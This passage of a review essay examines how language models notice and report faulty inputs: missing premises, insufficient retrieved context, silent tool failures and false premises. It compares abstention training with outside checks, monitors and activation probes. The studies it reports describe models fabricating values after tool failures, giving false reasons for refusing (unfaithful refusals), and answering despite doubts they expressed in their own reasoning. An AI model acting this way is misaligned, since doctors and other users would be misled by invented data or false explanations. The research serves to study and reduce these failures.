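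The transfer tests in the main papers mostly change the subject but keep the same type of fault. Qiu and colleagues found that GRIL also helped with general-knowledge and common-sense questions, but they had used the same procedure to remove premises from those questions. Gu and colleagues included questions on history, science and medicine, but the fault was again an omitted premise, and they averaged the results with those on maths. A model could do well on all of these tests by learning what deletions look like.

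Two other papers report different results on whether the ability to abstain transfers beyond the training task. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and then clarify what was wrong. The model also abstained better on two benchmarks it had never seen. One was the multiple-choice test by Madhusudhan and colleagues, which changes only an answer option, so there was no deleted sentence to spot. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models trained to abstain on questions about dates and periods kept only part of that ability on other subjects after supervised fine-tuning, and became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Transfer is possible, but a good score on the training task does not guarantee it.

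A better test would compare deletions that matter with deletions that don't. GRIL's procedure already produces both kinds, because it sets aside problems that are still solvable after losing a sentence. With hospital records, the test could remove the creatinine value from one copy and the patient's phone number from another. A model that checks its input should flag the first copy and treat the second like the untouched record. If it flags both at similar rates, it has learned to detect deletions whether or not they matter.

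The test also needs gaps that occurred naturally, such as patient records in which nobody had ordered a particular medical test, paired with the same patients' records after the result came in. It should also include faults other than missing information. The 8,220 questions that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses from AbstentionBench would be a start. They cover six reasons for abstaining, not just missing context, and each source dataset includes answerable questions as well. But the paper's model is trained to reply only "I don't know", whereas the test should require the model to name the faulty item and give no credit for naming the wrong one.

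## The view that checks belong outside the model

A fifth group would leave the model unchanged and have the surrounding system test the inputs and report any faults. The checks can be ordinary code, such as a rule that rejects an empty database field, or a second model that reads the inputs before the first one answers.

Their main argument is that a model reports signalled faults reliably but unsignalled ones poorly. Suppose a hospital database fails to return a creatinine value. If the tool payload, the content a tool returns to the model, reads "status: error", the failure is signalled and the model only has to pass it on. If the payload reads "status: ok" with an empty field, the failure is unsignalled. The model then has to detect the failure itself, and it may instead proceed as if the value were normal.

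Outside checks also suit models that users can't retrain, and developers can keep the same checks when they change models. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) add that whether a set of documents answers a question depends on the question and the documents, whichever model reads them. They argue that training a model to abstain mostly teaches it which answers it already knows.

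### Does the material contain an answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines what such a check should look for. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer follows from the supplied material. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Material that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

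The definition of sufficient context doesn't mention the true answer, so a system can apply it in use, before anyone knows the answer. For the same reason, context can be sufficient but false. If someone types a creatinine of 1.0 instead of 2.0, the record is still sufficient to calculate a dose, but the dose would be wrong.

To apply the definition automatically, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions that an answer depends on, including any hidden assumptions, and answer them from the documents. It then had to output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. On 115 difficult, human-labelled examples, this rater was right 93% of the time with one worked example in its prompt and 87% without. Searching the documents for the known right answer was 81% accurate, but a system in use wouldn't have that answer.

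The table shows how three models from 2024 handled the same examples, in percent.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |

These models are outdated, but the split is still useful. The wrong answers on the left come from knowledge gaps or reasoning errors, which better documents would not have prevented. Those on the right occurred because the models answered when the documents didn't support an answer.

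Abstaining whenever the rater finds the context insufficient would discard many correct answers. On larger benchmarks, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, some from information learned in training and some by luck on yes-or-no questions. The loss matters less in a hospital, because a model cannot have learned a patient's creatinine level in training.

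Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's verdict with the model's answer confidence, using logistic regression:

chance of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × verdict))

The verdict is 1 or 0, and the system learns a, b and c from questions with known answers. Suppose a = 2, b = −4 and c = −1.5, and the hospital accepts a 15% chance of error. The system then answers when its confidence is above 0.56 if the context is sufficient, but only above 0.93 if it is not, so the verdict changes the threshold but does not alone decide whether the system answers.

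When the system answered only the safest questions, adding the verdict to confidence raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on those questions by more than 10% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. It made no difference for the same model on the harder MuSiQue set, where the verdict received a weight of zero.

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer. On MuSiQue, the model's abstentions fell from 12% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. This training was much cruder than the reinforcement learning methods that came later, so the result is only weak evidence against them.

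### How the rater has held up

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues ran the same rater prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They paired sufficient inputs with insufficient ones from the same source and measured how often a scorer ranked the sufficient one higher, counting ties as half. For a rater that answers only yes or no, this measure equals its average accuracy on the two kinds of input. GPT-6 Luna scored 78% over six datasets, and 68% on news stories with a needed article removed.

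The tests differ too much for the drop from 93% to show that raters have got worse. Chen and colleagues took care to remove clues that reveal the label. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993. The same count scores 0.573, barely above guessing, when the unanswerable questions are ones that crowdworkers wrote about the same passages.

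The paper's own scorer, RINSE, adds up three signals. One measures whether the documents cover each part of the question, another whether any passage offers an answer, and the third whether a small language model's internal activations, after it reads the passages together, resemble its activations when the material is sufficient. RINSE scored 0.837 and took 37 milliseconds per question. On the news stories, which were invented so that no model could know the answers, it scored 0.773. P(True) and semantic entropy, calculated with a small model, scored 0.52 and 0.51. These low scores are evidence against the view that one confidence score is enough, at least with small models.

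As a gate, though, RINSE helped only modestly. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient documents. Putting RINSE in front of them reduced the average from 64% to 51%, but it also reduced the share of questions they answered when the documents were sufficient, from 86% to 78%. The gate therefore blocks more supported answers than unsupported ones unless more than about 38% of the inputs are insufficient.

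### Naming the gap and then looking for it

The method that Jain and Garimella proposed in December 2025, Identify-then-Verify, starts by naming the gap:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests five times what information is missing, with some randomness so that the suggestions can differ.
2. A program compares the meanings of the suggestions and picks the one most similar to the rest.
3. GPT-4o looks for the named item in the text. If it finds the item, the verdict is "sufficient". Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient", and the suggestion explains why.

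If the small model overlooked a creatinine value in a long record and listed it as missing, the third step should find it and prevent a false flag. Looking for a named item is easier than noticing that something is absent. Across the datasets, this step corrected up to 37% of the first two steps' errors.

The method did best on complicated questions. It was right 79% of the time on questions about BBC news articles, compared with 64% for GPT-4o with Joren and colleagues' rater prompt, and 72% of the time on the version of MuSiQue that includes unanswerable questions, compared with 59%. It did worse than GPT-4o on SQuAD 2.0 (70% to 83%) and on FaithEval, a test of strict reliance on the text (58% to 78%).

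Jain and Garimella trace the losses to disagreement about what counts as sufficient. In one benchmark, a passage crediting Metallica's 2004 earnings of $43.1 million to a tour counts as enough to establish what the tour earned. In FaithEval, a list of the companies that operate Victoria's railways doesn't count as enough to establish who owns the lines. When they told the verifier to accept only explicit statements, accuracy rose to 84% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90% on FaithEval. They made this change after studying the errors on those datasets, so a user who doesn't know the right setting in advance should expect lower accuracy.

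A more basic weakness is that the third step tests only whether an item is absent, not whether the answer depends on it. If the small model named the patient's phone number, GPT-4o would confirm that the record lacks one, and the system would wrongly raise a flag.

A system can also act on a named gap without asking the user. In *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a small judge model reads the evidence collected so far and either marks it as sufficient or fills in a short form describing what is missing. If the question is where the director of *Home Alone* was born, and the evidence shows that Chris Columbus directed it but not where he was born, the judge would enter "Chris Columbus" and "country of birth", which become the next search query. With Llama 3 8B writing the answers, 43% exactly matched the reference on HotpotQA, compared with 33% for the best earlier method using the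 same search engine. On TriviaQA, where one document is often enough, the figures were 72% and 71%.

Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a commercial system that also keeps searching until the context is sufficient. Repeated searching can't help if no document contains the needed fact. After four searches, Li and colleagues' system answers anyway, without passing on what is still missing.

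### Signalled and unsignalled failures

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the claim that models report the failures a system flags but struggle to infer the rest. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for invented facts, such as an account balance or a patient's haemoglobin, spread evenly over 16 subject areas and eight types of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool and received the same unusable payload however often it tried. It had no other way to find the value, so the right reply was always to report the failure.

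Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the replies into four classes. If a creatinine lookup returned "#Zx!!" with the status "ok", the classes would look like this:

- Honest report: "The laboratory system returned an unreadable value."
- Unfaithful refusal: "I am not permitted to see laboratory results." The model withholds the value but gives a false reason.
- Hedged answer: "The creatinine appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted."
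- Fabrication: "The creatinine is 1.0." Repeating "#Zx!!" as the result without a warning also counts.

The dishonest rate is the share of replies that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The main results exclude 336 requests for something the tool never claimed to provide, because a refusal giving that reason would be truthful. The dishonest rate on the other 688 requests was 14.10% when the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, and 10.17% without that instruction. The table gives the rates in percent for each type of failure, with 86 requests per type.

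| Failure | Payload | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error (signalled) | Status "error" with a code | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout (signalled) | Status "error" after the time limit | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Redacted | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted | Unreadable text in place of the value | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Stale | An outdated or unavailable value | 7.0 | 18.6 |
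| Wrong structure | The needed field is absent | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty | No data | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Truncated | Text that stops before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The contrast is striking, but the rows differ in more than their status. The signalled failures contained nothing that looked like a value. Among the unsignalled failures, dishonesty was much rarer when the value was visibly missing than when something else was in its place.

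In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the payload by making the same tool fail at the same point in a task and changing only what it returned. Agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 35% of runs after misleading partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after an explicit denial. Stating the failure explicitly helped, but 16% is still substantial. The tasks had several steps and agents could look for the data elsewhere, so some wrong answers probably came from failed workarounds. An error message may lead to an honest reply mainly when the model has no other way to get the data.

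Unfaithful refusals were rare in both the test by Sethi and colleagues and the study that introduced the category, *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026). With a neutral prompt, four older models produced one unfaithful refusal in 396 replies. When the prompt also asked them to protect privacy and data security, they produced 15 in 380, nine of which involved a medical records tool. An unfaithful refusal is worse than a vague reply because it leads a doctor who believes it to ask for permission while the database stays broken.

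Singh also reports fabrication in 56.6% of replies under the neutral prompt, far above the rate in the later test, but the label was broader. It included, for example, a reply stating that no profile data was available for a user after the tool had returned nothing. Many readers would consider that a fair report, and an empty list with the status "ok" may mean that there is no record.

### A required status line

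As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues propose a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model must write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It must choose FAILED whenever the payload lacks a usable value, and the instruction lists errors, empty results, redactions and unreadable text as examples.

This reduced the dishonest rate from 14.10% (97 replies) to 0.87% (6 replies). With instructions to check the payload but no status line, the rate was 4.5% when those instructions replaced the instruction to rely on the tool and 6.5% when they were added to it. The researchers conclude that the prompt has to name an alternative to answering. They also examined nine widely used agent frameworks (software kits for building agents), and none included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

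Ordinary code can read the line and stop the answer from going further. At least 99.7% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports. Nearly half of the replies that left the line out were fabrications, so a missing line is also a warning. Singh proposed searching replies for phrases such as "not authorized", but that method missed the one unfaithful refusal under the neutral prompt, in which the model blamed the limits of its functions.

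The status line worked less well inside the frameworks' own prompts. The dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often when told to rely on the tool, and less often when told to verify the payload. The figures for the status line come only from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the judge belonged to the same model family and one person checked just 30 of its decisions.

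Every payload in the test was unusable, which is the largest gap in the evidence. A model that wrote FAILED every time would have scored perfectly, so the test can't measure how many false flags the line causes. A hospital would need that number before using the line, since most lookups succeed.

The result also poses a problem for the view it is meant to support, because the system only supplies a place for the flag and the model still has to infer the failure from the payload. Unless Gemini was simply writing FAILED by habit, it could recognise nearly all of these failures and had lacked a reason to report them, as supporters of training believe.

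A remedy that sits more fully outside the model is to flag unsignalled failures before the model sees them. Sethi and colleagues leave this to future work. For the 80-year-old who needs enoxaparin, a few lines of code could do much of this. The limits here are illustrative.

| What the code finds | What it sends to the model |
|---|---|
| No creatinine in the record | Error: creatinine missing |
| A result older than the recommended interval | Error: creatinine out of date, with the value and date |
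| Two results from the same week that lead to different doses | Error: results conflict, with both values |
| A creatinine above 20 mg/dL | Error: implausible value, check the units |

### Checking the answer against the data

Code can also check a model's answer after the model writes it. Kaynar and colleagues built a test with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways during 30 tasks. Four agents, running on two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. They reached the right result in 45.6% of them, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%.

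The researchers then added a monitor. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can advise the agent up to five times. The final answer must also pass four checks:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. If the answer states no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
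3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection under the first check, since a correct total may not appear in the data.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The agent may revise a rejected answer once. With the monitor, correct results rose to 56.3% and fabrications fell to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated fewer answers with the monitor, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

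An early version used a language model to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers the model rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were right. This is good evidence for using code to check answers that can be checked that way.

The monitor did worst on truncated data, which produced the most fabrications, 38.3% without the monitor and 32.1% with it. Agents tend to accept plausible but incomplete results. In one task, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Recalculating from the same rows gives the same wrong total. The monitor did not intervene in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because no error had appeared. Checking the input would have worked better, for example by comparing the number of rows received with the number in the table.

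The agents also caught some faults through their own reasoning. When the researchers made them act without writing out their reasoning first, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on truncated data. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced the overall rate to 13.7% but didn't help with truncated data, because they didn't know that anything was missing.

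### When the error message is wrong

A declared failure can be false. Suppose an agent orders a new creatinine test and the connection times out after the laboratory has accepted the order. The agent sees an error and orders again, and the patient has blood drawn twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes that the system verify before it retries. After an unclear reply, code checks the current records to see whether the action took effect. It repeats the action only if the action did not take effect, and it waits and checks again if it can't tell. Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the system repeats the request, so the receiving program can discard the duplicate.

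They tested this in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite and two office tasks, running each combination 25 times. At the highest fault level, each relevant action had a 35% chance of timing out after it was sent, and smaller chances of other faults. The comparison agent retried without checking.

| Task | Fault level | Success without → with checks | Runs with duplicate actions without → with checks |
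|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

In the invoice rows, the agent nearly always finished the task but often did parts of it twice, so success alone is a poor measure. The gains are probably larger than they would be in a real system, because the comparison agent was prompted to retry blindly and leave out the keys, instructions a careful developer would not give.

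Checking mattered more than retrying. In a separate run of the customer task, the agent that retried blindly succeeded about 58% of the time, compared with about 80% for an agent that checked and never retried and about 72% for the full method. The sample was too small to show that retrying does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

### Raters make mistakes and rules have gaps

One objection to outside checks is that the rater is also a model and makes errors. Its job is easier, because it answers one narrow question instead of completing a task. But it may share the first model's weaknesses, since judge models can also overlook deleted steps. As with GRIL, false flags also accumulate when faults are rare. If 5% of a thousand records are insufficient, a rater that classifies 93% of both sufficient and insufficient records correctly would raise about 47 true flags and 67 false ones.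 At 78%, it would raise 39 true flags and 209 false ones. A rater of this quality is better used to shift a confidence threshold, as Joren and colleagues do, than to interrupt a doctor.

Code avoids this problem for conditions it can test exactly, but someone has to think of the conditions first. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues had to write a separate check for each kind of action, and a check that only confirmed an invoice existed would have passed an invoice with no amount. Kaynar and colleagues' recalculation step misread some tasks that required a converted total, so it rejected correct answers.

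Supporters can reply that a list of checks can be useful without being complete. Missing values, old dates and wrong units are common and easy to test for, and developers can add a rule each time a new fault comes to light. The model would still have to detect faults that the rules don't cover.

An incomplete list is risky if the system writes "status: ok" on everything that passes its rules, because it will also mark inputs with unforeseen faults as sound. The redacted values in Sethi and colleagues' test show how badly a model can handle a faulty input that is marked as sound. The system could instead list the checks it ran, for example "creatinine present, dated 3 May, within range, not compared with earlier results", to show the model and the doctor what had not been verified.

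## Whether models notice that something is missing or false

Supporters of training think that models often detect faulty inputs but don't report them, while supporters of outside checks think that models often fail to detect them. A model that detects faults needs something that leads it to report them, such as a reward or a status line, but pushing a model to report faults it can't detect will mostly produce false flags.

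A wrong reply doesn't show whether the model missed the fault or noticed it and didn't report it. Suppose two models recommend the full dose of enoxaparin for the 80-year-old whose record has no creatinine value. One wrote in its reasoning that creatinine was missing and then assumed 1.0, while the other never considered creatinine. Researchers therefore look for traces of the fault in what a model computes or writes before it answers. A trace is evidence that the model noticed the fault only if it appears much more often with faulty inputs than with sound ones.

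The evidence so far suggests that whether models notice a fault depends on the type of fault. Models often notice a gap that stops them from finishing a task, such as a missing number in a maths problem, and then fail to report it. They seem much worse at noticing a false statement that doesn't prevent them from finishing, or an omission that leaves the text reading normally.

### Doubts that never reach the answer

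Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models unanswerable questions. The simplest was "What is the value of a?" with no other information. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, worked on it for several minutes and answered 2.

The researchers also removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems. GPT-4o then checked each step of the models' reasoning for doubt that the problem could be solved. The last two columns show the average number of words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" per reply.

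| Model | Doubted the problem | Abstained | Doubt words, incomplete problem | Doubt words, original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% | 44.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies | 83.3% | 24.6% | 38.4 | 0.4 |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 16.0% | 84.8 | 7.8 |

The doubts appeared within the first four steps on average, but the models kept reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used about 3,250 tokens on an incomplete problem and 1,230 on an original one. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, abstained on 47% of the incomplete problems in about 200 tokens.

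This looks like a clear failure to report a known fault, but Fan and colleagues don't report how often models doubted the original problems, and a model that questioned every problem would also score 100%. The word counts partly address this concern, because doubt words were at least roughly four times as frequent on the incomplete problems, even after adjusting for the longer replies.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1 32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers. But when the researchers counted those expressions as abstentions, they also counted more mistaken abstentions on answerable questions,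 particularly with s1.1. That model had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so some of the doubt in its reasoning is stylistic.

Longer reasoning didn't help s1.1 abstain either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete maths problems and fell on another. They suspect that training rewards for definite answers are responsible. Abstention can also fall earlier in training. In a series of Llama models saved at successive stages, it fell sharply on questions with missing context when the models learned to imitate example replies, perhaps because few of the examples lacked context.

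### Interrupting the model

Researchers can find out more directly what a model has noticed by stopping it partway and asking. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this with five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (AAAI 2026). They gave the models 1,000 maths problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague, and told them in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

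The models did so on 18% to 52% of the problems. On 17% to 29%, they invented the missing details and answered. On the remaining 31% to 54%, they were still reasoning when they reached the 10,000-token limit.

The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at natural breaks and asked for an answer. The models replied "I don't know" at one or more breaks on 19% to 47% of the problems where they had gone on to invent details, and on 53% to 85% of those where they had never finished. Each model had many chances per problem to give this correct reply. Averaged across breaks, the models gave it only 6% to 37% of the time in the invented answers, compared with 70% to 87% on problems where they eventually abstained. So the models had often noticed the gap when they never finished, but many of the invented answers came with only a weak sign of doubt.

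Liu and colleagues rely more on a second question. At each break, they asked why the problem was unanswerable, and found a correct explanation for 81% to 99% of the failed problems. But that question tells the model there is a gap, and finding a gap it has been told about is much easier than suspecting one. The result shows that the models could understand the gap, which matters for training, but not that they had already noticed it.

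Their best evidence comes from a probe trained on the models' activations during 2,000 pairs of sound and damaged problems. By the end of the reasoning, it could tell new sound problems from damaged ones with over 80% accuracy for most of the models. They then ran the probe while the models worked. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system ended the reasoning with an instruction not to guess and to say "I don't know" if anything was missing.

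With a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on sound problems fell only from 62% to 61%. With Qwen3 14B, abstention rose from 54% to 78%, and accuracy fell from 67% to 65%. If the activations had held no information about whether something was missing, the instruction would have interrupted sound problems as often as unanswerable ones. The probe might have learned to detect signs of how the problems were altered, since its training problems came from the same collection. But on a second collection of maths problems, the intervention still raised the Llama model's abstention from 31% to 55% without noticeably reducing accuracy on sound ones.

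### Answerability in the activations

In July 2026, Wagner asked whether such information also exists outside maths, and whether answer confidence already captures it. He credits two earlier studies with the basic discovery. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's activations can encode that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it confidently. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) found that a single direction in the activations carries much of this information, and that shifting the activations along it changes how often a model abstains.

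Wagner extended earlier work by sorting questions into three classes and measuring both signals on the same questions. Correct-answerable questions have an answer that the model gets right, wrong-answerable questions have an answer that the model gets wrong, and unanswerable questions have no determinate answer. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions from SelfAware, a collection whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical. For most models he used 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions.

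Each model answered every question once. Wagner calculated answer confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. For the answerability score, he trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, rescaled so that 0 is typical:

| Class | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
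| Correct-answerable | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong-answerable | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong answers and unanswerable questions, but it is about the same for those last two. The answerability score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it is about the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

The training labels could have caused this pattern, because the probe was trained to group answerable questions together whether the model got them right or wrong. Wagner therefore trained another probe without the answerable questions the model got wrong. This probe still grouped those questions with the other answerable ones, separating them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

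### A control that counts words

The probe's scores on SelfAware are very high, but much of that success doesn't require a language model. A simple classifier based only on which words each question contained reached an AUROC of 0.87, because philosophical questions use different words from factual ones.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. He used 500 of these and 500 with sound premises. Both kinds come from the same forum and period, so vocabulary is a much weaker clue to which kind a question is. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, or sound premises from false ones.

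| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, with a trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probes on the activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

The drop from 0.97–0.99 to 0.69–0.78 is the most important result in the paper. The activations contain some information about false premises that is missing from the output, so part of the failure is in reporting. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 still ranks a false-premise question and a sound one in the wrong order a quarter of the time. If the activations separate the two no better than that, the model only partly detects false premises.

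A probe is a simple tool, and a better tool might find more. The information it found seems to be about answerability in general, because the probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining.

Answer confidence can sometimes be used to detect a bad question. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about invented countries, confidence alone reached 0.90, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. Confidence fails on questions about familiar things, which the model can readily answer. A missing creatinine value is closer to the familiar case, since a model's training data includes many discussions of kidney function and it can easily supply a typical number.

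### Asking the model to check the premise

If models already notice false assumptions and only need to be told to report them, a prompt should be enough. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE by adding an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. He also tried adding the instruction only to the 35% of questions that the probe rated least answerable, or only to a random selection of similar size.

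| When the model received the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| At random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe score was low | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Neither model challenged any premise without the instruction. With it, Llama challenged most of the false premises but also more than half of the true ones, objecting, for example, that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is. Qwen challenged true and false premises equally often. The instruction made the models more likely to object but no better at recognising false premises.

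Routing by probe made the challenges more precise, but by less than the rough tripling Wagner claims. In this test, where half the questions had false premises, the share of Llama's challenges directed at false premises rose from 56% to 75%. In the forum's natural mix, about 250 of every thousand questions would have false premises. Always giving the instruction would produce 185 correct challenges and about 430 mistaken ones. Routing would produce 105 of each, so half the challenges would still be mistaken, and the model would miss more than half of the false premises.

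A model can also challenge a false premise but give the wrong correction. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched the dataset's corrections in an automatic comparison, though the comparison probably rejected some valid rewordings.

Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a prompt that described when to abstain, which increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. Their 20 datasets include many questions that plainly have no known answer, whereas a false premise in an ordinary-looking question is harder to spot. They too doubt that a prompt can give a model an ability to reason about uncertainty that it lacks.

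### Two thresholds instead of one

The system can also combine the two scores, letting the model answer only if its answerability score is above one threshold and its answer confidence is above another. If the answerability score is too low, the system can ask for the missing creatinine result. If only the confidence is too low, it can repeat the calculation.

Wagner set a separate limit for each kind of mistake. The system could answer no more than 15% of the unanswerable questions and no more than 50% of the answerable ones that the model would get wrong. He chose the thresholds on one set of questions, then checked on a second set that both limits held, allowing for chance. On a third set, he counted how many of the model's correct answers the system still gave.

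With Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds kept 12 of 16 correct answers. A threshold on confidence alone kept five, because it had to be strict enough to also exclude the unanswerable questions. A trained combination of the two scores kept 13, so the main reason to use separate thresholds is to learn why a question went unanswered, rather than to answer more questions. With Qwen2.5 14B, neither confidence alone nor the trained combination met both limits. The two-threshold rule met both and kept eight of 17 correct answers, compared with six for a threshold on answerability alone.

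These numbers are too small to rank the methods, and SelfAware's distinctive wording makes the answerability score higher than it would be on other datasets. On CREPE, four of the five models could keep from answering more than 15% of false-premise questions, but only by refusing at least three-quarters of the sound questions, which a hospital wouldn't accept from a system meant to save doctors time.

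### Whether the output already contains the information

A probe can score well because a model's output leaves out information the model has computed, or only because the model's threshold for reporting that information is badly set. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) separates these possibilities with a task that allows only two answers. Models with up to 8 billion parameters were asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half had one change that made them invalid.

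Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model favoured "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, but it favoured "yes" for invalid ones too, so its answer never changed. Moving the threshold on this gap by a single fitted amount raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

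With the 4B and 8B models, the output scores alone reached 0.98 and the probe added about 0.01. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. They also tested whether the model could track an ant's moves on a grid. On long paths, the output scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing for either method to recover.

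The same comparison can be applied to Wagner's results, although judging a logical argument isn't the same as checking an input. When he asked Qwen2.5 7B whether each CREPE question's premise was sound, its average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false ones. The model leaned heavily towards approval, so a higher threshold would have caught more false premises. But the AUROC of those scores, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.64, only a little better than guessing. The best probe of the model's activations reached 0.77. So for this model, part of the failure came from a badly set threshold, and part came from information in the activations that didn't reach its answers. Neither method closed the remaining gap between 0.77 and 1.0.

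### False statements that fill the gap

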